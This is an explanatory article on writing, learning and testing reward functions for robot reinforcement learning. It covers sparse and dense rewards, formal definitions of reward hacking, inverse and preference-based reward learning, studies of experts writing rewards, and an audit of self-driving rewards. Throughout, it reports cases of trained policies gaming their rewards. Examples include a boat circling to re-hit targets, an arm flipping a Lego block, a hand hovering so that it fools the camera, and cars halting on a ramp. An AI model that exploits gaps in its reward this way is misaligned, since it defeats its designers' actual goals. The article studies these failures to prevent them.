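# Robust reward functions for robots: how rewards are written, learned and tested

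## Rewards, policies and what it means for a reward to be robust

A reward function is the rule that gives a robot a number for each state, action or episode during training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program adjusts the robot's behaviour by trial and error to maximise the total of these numbers. Engineers use RL for tasks such as grasping, walking and opening drawers, partly because a designer only needs to know how to rate attempts at the task, not how to solve it, as Roy points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

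The drawback is that the robot learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward, which may not be what the designer intended. Better algorithms do not help. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *Specification gaming* that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the robot is in a state s, which for an arm over a table might list the joint angles and the position of a cube. It takes an action a, such as a motor command. The dynamics, T(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each possible next state s′, and they cover the robot's body as well as the table and the cube. The reward function returns a number r = R(s, a). The robot chooses its actions according to a policy, π(a | s), which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

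The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Roy gives a rule of thumb that a policy effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so γ = 0.99 means about 100 steps. Robosuite, a simulation package for robot arms, runs at 20 commands a second by default, so 100 steps take five seconds.

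Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π). It typically starts with a policy that acts roughly at random, runs it for many episodes, makes the actions that preceded high returns more likely, and repeats. The reward function R is the only part of this loop that specifies the task.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for lifting a cube is a sparse reward, which is 1 when the cube is up and 0 otherwise. It is easy to write but hard to learn from, because a robot moving at random gets no feedback until it happens to complete a lift. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, the dungeon game NetHack, where winning is so rare that rewarding it alone gives no usable signal. Researchers therefore train on the game score, and in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters.

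A dense reward gives credit for partial progress. In robosuite's cube-lifting task, the robot receives up to 1 per step for bringing the gripper near the cube, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020), which trains an arm in the same simulator, computes the reaching term as 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance to the cube in metres. This term is 0.04 at 20 cm, 0.54 at 5 cm and 0.90 at 1 cm, so even a clumsy movement toward the cube increases it.

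A policy can collect partial credit without finishing the task. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course, a trained policy circled a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Dharna and colleagues report the same pattern in StarCraft II, where a reward for damage led policies to let enemy shields regenerate in order to damage the shields again.

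So there are two demands on a reward. A robot must be able to learn from it, and the behaviour that earns the most must be the intended one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes these as pulling against each other: shaping terms speed up learning but may bias the objective, while a binary completion flag is faithful and often too sparse. (Potential shaping, a restricted form of dense term that leaves the optimal policy alone, avoids the bias.)

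### A cube-lifting reward that pays for hovering

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* illustrates its vocabulary with a robot that must pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds, under the reward R = reach + lift + hold. Suppose a designer fills in the terms like this (the numbers are illustrative):

- reach pays 1 per step while the gripper is within 3 cm of the cube and the cube is on the table;
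- lift pays 0.5 per step while the cube is off the table;
- hold pays 80, once, when the cube has stayed at the target height for two seconds, and the episode then ends.

Otherwise the episode runs for 1,000 steps. Take γ = 0.99, 20 steps a second, and a gripper that starts beside the cube.

A quick, competent lift takes 20 steps to grasp and raise the cube and 40 more to hold it. The reach term contributes 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99¹⁹ = 18.2. The lift term contributes 13.5 over the next 40 steps, and the hold reward, discounted by 0.99⁶⁰, contributes 43.8, for a total of 75.5. A robot that hovers beside the cube for the whole episode receives 1 per step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Hovering earns more than lifting, even though the reward for success is 80 times the per-step reward for reaching, because success ends the episode and the robot stops receiving per-step rewards.

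The obvious fix is to increase the reward for lifting. The table compares this with increasing the reward for the hold, and adds a third behaviour, in which the robot carries the cube just below the target height and never completes the task.

| Weights | Quick lift | Hovering | Carrying the cube too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach 1, lift 0.5, hold 80 | 75.5 | 100 | 59 |
| reach 1, **lift 2**, hold 80 | 116 | 100 | 182 |
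| reach 1, lift 0.5, **hold 200** | 141 | 100 | 59 |

Raising the lift weight to 2 gives a quick lift a higher return than hovering, but it gives loitering with the cube a higher return than either. Raising the hold reward to 200 works, at least among these three behaviours, but most of the return then depends on the code that decides whether the cube is being held. If that code checks only the cube's height, a robot that wedges the cube against its own arm also gets the 200. Krakovna and colleagues describe a real case like this. A robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The trained arm flipped the red block over instead.

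The repaired reward may also be slow to learn from. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad output can stall training if its reward is above the starting policy's average, even if it is below that of the best output. If we treat a whole episode as the output, hovering is one such case, because its reward of 100 is more than random flailing earns but less than the best output's 141. A robot that has learned to hover loses some of that reward each time it tries to grasp and fails.

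Changing the discount factor can also bring back the original problem, even if R stays the same. With γ = 0.999 and the repaired weights, hovering has a return of 632 and a quick lift has a return of 227.

Other designs avoid the conflict. In robosuite, every episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and the robot receives 2.25 per step while the cube is lifted but at most 1 while hovering, so it has no reason to delay. *AnyBody* (2025), a benchmark for manipulation with different robot bodies, ends its pushing task on success, but its dense term is minus the distance to the goal, so the robot is penalized at every step until it succeeds.

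### Specification failure and reward hacking

The hovering robot is a specification failure, meaning a policy that scores well on its reward but doesn't do what the designer intended. Reward hacking is the process that leads to such a policy, as optimization finds and exploits a gap between the reward and the intended task. To detect either one, experimenters need a second measure, called the ground-truth reward, which they treat as the real objective. In a simulator, they can often compute it directly from the positions of the objects.

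*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′). In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values at 2. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it never reverses the owner's ranking of two cleaning plans.

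The definition is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all stochastic policies are considered, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Almost any imperfect reward worth using is therefore hackable in principle, but we can infer little from this about whether a given training run will go wrong.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice. It requires the reward to be a reasonable stand-in for the true one, which rules out cases such as training on the negative of the true reward, where the behaviour would be terrible but nobody would call it hacking. According to the restatement in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the stand-in must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs when the policy optimal for the stand-in earns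 less true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, hovering counts as hacking if the reference policy sometimes lifted the cube.

### Rewards that nobody writes by hand

Reward weights are hard to get right, so an alternative is to infer the reward from something people can supply more easily. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers it from demonstrations. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines IRL as finding the reward function that best explains a demonstrator's observed behaviour. In one early success, IRL recovered an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, and a remote-controlled helicopter then learned advanced manoeuvres through RL on the recovered reward.

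IRL infers a reward from demonstrations, while behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions. Cloning is ordinary supervised learning that fits a policy to make the recorded action as probable as possible in each recorded state. It does not infer the purpose of the actions, and its small errors compound as the robot drifts into states that the recordings do not cover. With IRL, the robot uses the inferred reward to learn its own actions by trial and error, and these may be quite different from the demonstrator's if its arm is different. However, many rewards fit the same demonstrations, including one that is zero everywhere. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) tries to single out a reward that will transfer.

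People who cannot demonstrate a task can often still say which of two attempts was better. In the method Roy describes, a person watches two short clips of behaviour, A and B, and picks one. A neural network assigns a reward to every step, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the totals R(A) and R(B) into a probability that the person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

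If the totals are equal, the predicted probability of choosing A is one half. If A is ahead by 1, it is 73 percent, and if A is ahead by 3, it is 95 percent. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible, while RL trains the policy on the network's current output. The formula uses only the difference between the totals, so adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point.

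The third source is video. A visual reward model is a neural network that scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and a description of the task. One such model, Robometer, takes eight frames of an attempt and returns a probability of success at the last frame (Luo, Xu and colleagues, *CriticHack*, 2026). Such models are appealing because one model might serve many tasks, without new demonstrations or comparisons for each.

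### Three senses of robust

A reward is robust to changed dynamics if it still leads to the intended behaviour when engineers use it to train a new policy for a heavier object, a different floor or another robot body. Arora and Doshi repeat Stuart Russell's argument that rewards should transfer better than policies, because a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless without changing the goal. This is true of a reward that specifies only the goal, but the cube reward with the hold bonus of 200 mixes the goal with hints. Suppose the cube is slippery and two lifts in five send it off the table, after which the robot receives no more reward. Attempting a lift is now worth about 92 and hovering is still worth 100, so the reward favours hovering. A sparse reward for the two-second hold would still favour lifting.

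A reward-learning method can also be robust to a different or imperfect demonstrator, meaning that it recovers much the same goal from a novice, or from a rater who makes mistakes, as from an expert. IRL usually assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. A nervous operator who pauses beside the cube before every grasp breaks that assumption, and a method that treats each pause as deliberate could learn to reward being beside the cube for its own sake, as the hand-written hovering reward did.

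The remaining sense is robustness to optimization by the policy being trained. A learned reward is, at best, accurate about behaviour like that in its training data, but RL searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour absent from that data. Luo and colleagues cite a result by Fluri and colleagues that low prediction error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret (the shortfall in true return) for a policy trained on it. In Luo and colleagues' own experiments, for example, Robometer separated successful drawer-openings from failures fairly well, yet fine-tuning a policy on its scores raised the rate of task success by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9.

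Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others. The wrong-drawer failures rose even though the simulated task and the robot, and therefore the dynamics, stayed the same. Conversely, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted a reward to the ground truth in small grid worlds and found that policies trained on it did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward. But the two functions gave quite different values, and in a new environment the behaviour favoured by the learned one would have earned no true reward.

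Tolerating human error does not protect a reward against optimization either. Raters' random mistakes tend to average out over many comparisons. But in a grasping experiment that Krakovna and colleagues recount, the simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. Anyone watching from that camera would be prone to the same mistake, so more ratings from that angle would not have helped much. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues for depth.

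Even the optimization test depends on which policy is trained on the reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that rewards learned from preferences can work for the policy trained alongside them but fail to train a new policy from scratch. Such a reward is corrected mainly on the behaviour of the first policy, while a new policy starts from a different point and makes different mistakes.

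## Studies of people writing rewards

Hand-written rewards, like learned ones, can depend on the training setup, and people with RL experience often get them wrong even on very small tasks. People usually design rewards by trial and error. They write a reward, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does, and adjust the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their most recent reward this way. They also watched 30 people use this method.

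### Thirty experts and four numbers

The 30 participants came from four US research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, and the others were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. They had an hour each to pick a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for a task called Hungry Thirsty, and they thought aloud as they worked. Each earned $40, plus $10 if their trained agent finished in the top ten.

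In Hungry Thirsty, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. Under a good policy, the agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty and walks back to the water.

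A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each state of the agent: [hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]. The reward that matches the score is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives the agent 1 whenever it is not hungry. Every algorithm available to the participants could learn from this reward, but 97 percent of them used other values to give the agent hints.

Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward using a planning method called value iteration, so that poor training could not explain a failure. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the intended behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Overall, 53 percent of the experts wrote a reward that failed in at least one layout.

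One of the failed rewards gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. Its designer had scored each state by how good it seemed. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.3 per step, so it collects 60 over an episode without ever eating, even though each number sounds sensible on its own.

Compare a trip to food nine steps away that goes well:

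- walking there without getting thirsty pays 9 × 0.3 = 2.7;
- nine steps of eating pay 9;
- a last bite, as thirst arrives, pays −0.35;
- walking back hungry and thirsty pays −9;
- drinking pays 0.3.

The trip earns 2.65 in 29 steps, while standing at the water for 29 steps earns 8.7. Most trips go worse, because the chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is 0.9⁹, or 39 percent. Standing at the water therefore earns more than making the trip, which is the same failure as with the robot that hovers beside the cube.

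Another participant pointed out the same problem, that an agent would collect positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward they submitted, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], still gives 0.5 for being only hungry. The effect depends on how far the food is from the water. Ignoring discounting, going back and forth between them averages about 0.62 per step when they are three steps apart, which is better than the 0.5 for staying at the water. When they are nine steps apart, it averages about 0.39, so the best policy is never to leave the water for food.

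Booth and colleagues trace most of the invalid rewards to this habit of grading states one at a time. In the transcripts, 83 percent of the experts did this, while 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over an episode.

The study shows that expertise isn't enough to get a reward right, even when there are only four numbers to choose and a sparse reward already works. The 53 percent isn't an estimate of how often robotics teams fail, because a team would have weeks rather than an hour and would notice an agent that never ate. But a team that tested only nearby food would have approved several rewards that fail with distant food. Such errors are harder to find with a walking robot than on a grid, because nobody can compute the robot's best policy exactly.

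### Rewards that suit only one learning algorithm

Trial and error also tunes a reward to the algorithm the designer is using. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. A reward is overfit to one learning context (an algorithm, its settings and an environment) if another reward produces worse policies in that context but better ones across a wider range of contexts.

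To see how common this is, they trained agents on 5,196 rewards with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. They ranked the rewards by the score agents accumulated during training, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Agents trained on the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] accumulated between 5,000 and 20,000 points with a discount factor of 0.99 and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8.

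Changing the algorithm had similar effects. The rankings of 107 rewards written by the participants were mostly unrelated across four algorithms, and the highest correlation between any two rankings was 0.25. Over 5,000 training episodes, one reward led to 232,055 non-hungry steps with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C.

The participants' own choices are weaker evidence. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68 percent) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their final one. But a reward counted as clearly better if it scored 20,000 more points over 5,000 episodes, or four steps out of 200 per episode, with any one of three standard algorithms. Some differences were much larger. One participant tried a reward that averaged about 28 non-hungry steps per episode with DDQN, then submitted one that averaged 0.2.

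When a robotics team compares two algorithms using a reward it tuned with the first, the second may look worse only because nobody tuned the reward for it.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A reward that fails when food is far away still gives evidence of what its designer wanted when food was near. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had already based a method on this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot, Rob, that relies on a terrain classifier. Rob later comes across lava, which Alice never considered. The classifier's output is meaningless there, so the reward for crossing lava is arbitrary, and Rob may drive in. Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence of what she wanted in the environments she wrote it for. Those environments contained no lava, so her reward gives no evidence about lava, and a cautious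 planner can avoid it.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) used the same inference to make rewards easier to write. Normally a designer looks for one reward that works in all the training environments, and a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. In this method, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment and a program combines them.

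1. The designer writes weights w for environment M, and a planner finds the best trajectory under those weights, ξ(w).
2. The program considers many candidates θ for the true reward and calculates how good ξ(w) is according to each.
3. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour by their own standards. The probability of writing w, if the true reward is θ, is

   P(w | θ, M) = exp(β R(ξ(w); θ)) / Z(θ)

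   where β sets how reliable the designer is. Z(θ) adds up the same exponential over the other rewards the designer could have written, which the program estimates from a random sample. Without Z(θ), a candidate that rated every trajectory highly would look well supported.
4. It multiplies these probabilities across the environments, along with a prior:

   P(θ | w₁, …, w_N) ∝ P(θ) × P(w₁ | θ, M₁) × … × P(w_N | θ, M_N)

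5. In a new environment, the robot maximises its expected reward under this distribution, which for a weighted sum of features means using the average weights.

In a small example with invented numbers, a robot arm can reach across a table by a short path close to a vase or by a long path around it. Under candidate A, the vase is fragile, and the long path scores 3 and the short one 1. Under candidate B, the vase doesn't matter, and the long path scores 2 and the short one 3. Suppose half of the possible rewards lead to each path, β is 1 and both candidates are equally likely at first. The designer writes a reward that leads to the long path. The probability of this is 0.88 under A and 0.27 under B, so the probability of A rises from 50 to 77 percent. A second environment with the same result raises it to 91 percent. A reward written for a table with no vase would leave the probability of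 A unchanged, whatever weight the designer had given to vases.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method on non-practitioners recruited online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Thirty people adjusted sliders to set rewards for five grid worlds, and 60 did the same for a simulated seven-joint arm. The arm's reward had four weights, for its distances to a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Each participant used both methods. Across the two tasks, writing separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time on average and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments.

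Some of this could have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work, so the researchers also applied the inference to the single rewards that people had written for all the environments together. That reduced the regret of those rewards, but separate rewards still did significantly better.

In follow-up experiments on grid worlds with five terrain types, the advantage of separate design depended on how many types each environment contained. Separate design did best with three or four. When all five were present, the designer had to balance them all under either method, and the two methods performed about equally well. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

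The method seems well suited to a robot that works in many kinds of room, each with some of the relevant objects. However, the participants saw the desired trajectory on screen and only had to find weights that reproduced it. A real designer also has to decide what the arm should do and which features to include, and the inference cannot add a feature the designer left out. Planning with the average weights also removes the caution that would keep Rob out of the lava, although Ratner and colleagues note that a risk-averse planner could use the same distribution.

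Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this line of work, since so many of their experts' rewards were right for only some layouts. They also cite a later tool by He and Dragan (2021) that looks for environments where a draft reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer.

### An audit of driving rewards

Published rewards have similar problems, even though their designers had far more than an hour to write them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used RL for self-driving cars. They examined ten of these in detail, usually with help from the people who wrote them. They applied eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four in the table indicates a flaw in the reward, and failing any of the others is a warning.

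| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Pay for a way of driving rather than an outcome | 13 of 19 publications, for example a bonus for overtaking |
| Preference order | A worse drive that earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | Driving that still pays at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that the reward encourages | One subtle case, a racing car that kept to the centre of the track |
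| Missing attributes | Outcomes that the reward ignores, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Outcomes that the reward counts twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until an algorithm learns well | All 8 publications whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | No discount factor, step length or rule for ending episodes | 9 of 10 publications |

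The preference check compares two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the second.

The reward published with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which is measured from 0 to 1, and up to 2 each for overlapping the sidewalk or the other lane. Suppose a car reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route, with maximum damage and entirely in the other lane. It receives 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501, while a car that stays parked receives 0. The damage weight would have to be about 25 million times larger for the crash to score less than staying parked.

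A policy trained on this reward would not necessarily crash, because finishing the route safely earns 1,003. The problem arises when a policy cannot drive safely every time, since it then gains nothing by staying parked. The risk check measures how bad the driving can get before parking becomes the better option. It finds the success probability p at which

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash).

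One of the two rewards that passed the preference check was for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing takes four seconds and scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second limit scores −1. A car that crosses safely with probability p = 0.83, crashing about one time in six, therefore scores the same on average as a car that stays put. That is one crash every 110 metres. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving and staying put score the same at one crash per kilometre, about 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US.

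These are estimates, because Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths and speeds for some publications and left out discounting. But the gaps are so wide that other reasonable assumptions would hardly change the outcome. The seven rewards that rank the crash higher also include one for a racing game.

Designers may have set the penalties low on purpose, because heavy penalties for early crashes may teach a learner never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest setting the true penalty at the level people want, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the driving improves.

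### Scoring a reward against a ranking

The preference check gives a yes or no for one pair of drives. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended it to a score over many pairs, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which attempt in each pair is better, and a program checks whether the better one also has the higher return. If P pairs agree and Q disagree, and there are no ties, the coefficient is

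(P − Q) / (P + Q)

It is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. With ties, the denominator becomes √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)), where X is the number of pairs tied only in return and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgment.

Their example again uses a car, with a return of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a crash therefore has an expected return of 4, which ranks it above staying parked, although a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

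The score needs no ground-truth reward. Potential shaping does not affect it as long as both attempts in a pair start from the same state and there is no time limit, because the shaping terms then cancel except for −Φ(first state), which is the same in both returns.

To find out whether the score helps, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 RL practitioners pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty and asked which reward in each pair better matched an expert's ranking of 12 attempts. Each participant made four choices under each of three conditions: with the rewards alone, with their coefficients added, and with both the coefficients and a plot comparing the rankings. A choice counted as correct if the chosen reward produced better policies across several algorithms and settings.

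| Condition | Correct choices | Average time compared with rewards only |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | – |
| With coefficient | 93% | 49% less |
| With coefficient and plot | 95% | 40% less |

The improvements in choice were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not after correction for multiple comparisons. The times also exclude the time needed to produce the ranking.

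Some of the pairs show how hard it is to judge a reward function by reading it. In one pair, agents trained on [−5, 0, 3.25, 5] averaged 31.6 non-hungry steps, and agents trained on [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5] averaged 1.2. The two functions differ only in the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and the earlier agent stayed at the water because of that same reward.

The test favoured the coefficient, however, because the ranking came from the task's true score and not from a human expert. Participants could do well just by picking the reward function with the higher coefficient. With a real expert, the coefficient depends on that person's judgment, which a misleading camera angle could distort. It also covers only the attempts in the list. If nobody includes an episode of hovering beside the cube, a function that gives hovering the highest reward can still have a perfect coefficient of 1.

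### From choosing rewards to tuning and learning them

A year later, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could see the return their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

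Policies trained on the final rewards reached the landing pad in 63 percent of trials for the group with the coefficient and 20 percent for the group without it (p = 0.042, one-sided). The difference is large, but both groups were very small. The group without the coefficient had five people, and its average had a standard error of 20 percentage points. That is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. A second person with an equally successful reward would have doubled the group's average.

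The coefficient lowered participants' reported workload by 30 percent, but tuning was still slow. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient, compared with 50 times without it. Training takes too long to fit in a session, so they never saw a policy trained on their weights. For the same reason, the researchers did not compare the coefficient with tools in which a language model writes the reward.

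So Muslimani and colleagues had a program learn the weights from the comparisons instead. The usual way is to fit the Bradley–Terry formula, but in that method a pair that the model gets badly wrong keeps pulling on the weights at nearly full strength, even if the person had simply made a mistake. Their alternative, Soft-TAC, minimises

1 − average of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two attempts, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and α controls how sharply the function responds to a difference. The tanh function flattens out, so a hopeless pair has almost no pull. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, the model may never correct its mistake.

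Learning rewards from comparisons saved people the tuning, but the learned rewards did not match a good hand-written reward in either task. On Lunar Lander, rewards learned with Soft-TAC from the 148 comparisons led to a 70 percent success rate, against 50 percent for the usual method, but the difference was not significant. The Soft-TAC rewards did significantly better than those people had tuned without the coefficient, and about as well as those tuned with it. Lunar Lander's built-in reward led to a 100 percent success rate. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, both methods ended with a true return of about 1,000, while training directly on the true reward reached 2,540.

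The results were better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the program learned a single weight, for progress along the track, from 1,429 comparisons labelled by lap time. The usual method produced a weight of 0.5, half the default, and cars trained with it took 277.7 seconds a lap, compared with 276.0 for cars trained on the default reward. Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7.0, and cars trained with it took 270.7 seconds.

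The researchers also used it to learn an aggressive driving style from 118 comparisons. They had identified aggression partly by collisions and trips off the track. The learned reward had almost no penalty for collisions. Cars trained on it hit other cars and left the track more often than those trained on the default reward, but they did not attempt significantly more overtakes or finish in better positions.

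## Simulation experiments that vary the reward

In a simulator, researchers can keep the robot and the task fixed, train policies on different rewards, and compare what the policies do. Early experiments used rewards written by people. More recent ones use language models to write hundreds of rewards and keep the one that produces the highest-scoring policy.

### Four rewards for stacking two bricks

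Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. They compared four rewards and trained ten policies on each. The most detailed reward paid the following at each step:

- 1 if the bricks were stacked;
- otherwise, if the first brick was at least 3 cm above the table, 0.25 plus up to 0.25 more as it got closer to its place on the second brick;
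- otherwise, 0.125 if the fingers were around the first brick;
- otherwise, up to 0.125, depending on how close the fingers were to it.

The other three rewards leave out some of these terms.

| Reward | What it pays for | What the arm learned |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Stacking (1) | Nothing |
| Grasp | Stacking (1), lifting (0.25) | To grasp, slowly |
| Reach and grasp | Stacking (1), lifting (0.25), reaching (0.125) | To grasp sooner, but not to stack |
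| Full composite | All of these, plus the two distance terms | To stack |

All four rewards give the most for stacking. A policy that stacks the bricks after 50 steps gets 100 over the rest of the episode, while one that holds the brick in the air throughout gets at most 37.5 under the reach-and-grasp reward. The arm still got stuck at grasping, because that reward gives the same 0.25 wherever it carries the brick. Random movements almost never lead from a grasp to a finished stack, so the arm never discovered the larger reward.

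Small mistakes in the reward terms also caused failures, including the flipped Lego block that Krakovna and colleagues describe. With another version of the reward, the arm did not stack the brick because lowering it ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With a third, the arm learned a grasp unsuitable for stacking.

Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of these reward terms. They started each training episode partway through a successful attempt by an already trained controller, so the arm was often close to finishing the task. With these starting states, all ten policies learned to stack from the sparse reward within a million steps. This method needs a demonstrator or a controller that can already do the task, but the designer has fewer reward terms to get wrong.

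### Flawed rewards and more capable learners

A flawed reward may work well with a weak learner and fail with a stronger one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine deliberately flawed rewards and scored them on the true rewards. Their main measure of capability was the size of the policy's neural network, which they varied by two to four orders of magnitude. Only the traffic task, in which the policy drives some of the cars, is close to robotics. The other tasks were setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid.

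They classified the flaws as follows:

- Misweighting: the reward includes the right things in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for acceleration, which increases emissions.
- Ontological misspecification: the reward uses the wrong quantity to measure a concept, such as average speed instead of commute time to measure congestion.
- Scope misspecification: the reward covers too small an area or period, such as speeds on the highway but not on the streets around it.

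| Task | Flaw in the reward | Type | Effect of larger networks on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Misweighting | No drop |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Misweighting | Abrupt drop |
| Traffic | Speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Abrupt drop |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Abrupt drop |
| COVID | Health cost too small | Misweighting | No drop |
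| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Abrupt drop |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No drop |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No drop |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of total cost | Ontological | Gradual drop |

In one traffic task, cars had to merge from a ramp onto a highway, and the reward was average speed. Suppose, for illustration, that 18 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If the two merge, all 20 cars drive at 20 m/s. If they stop on the ramp, the other 18 drive at 25 m/s, and the average speed rises to 22.5 m/s. But if the two cars wait for five minutes and then drive at 25 m/s, the average time to cover a kilometre also rises, from 50 seconds to 70. In the experiment, small networks learned to merge, slowing the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, networks learned to stop on the ramp, and the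 true reward fell sharply, with no sign of this in the results for small networks.

In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals began to fill up. This kept both infections and the average level of restrictions low, but early restrictions would probably have been unpopular, and the flawed reward did not include popularity. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall, even after counting the emergency visits it prevented. How to judge this result depends more on whose preferences count, because a patient who could easily afford the insulin might still prefer the treatment.

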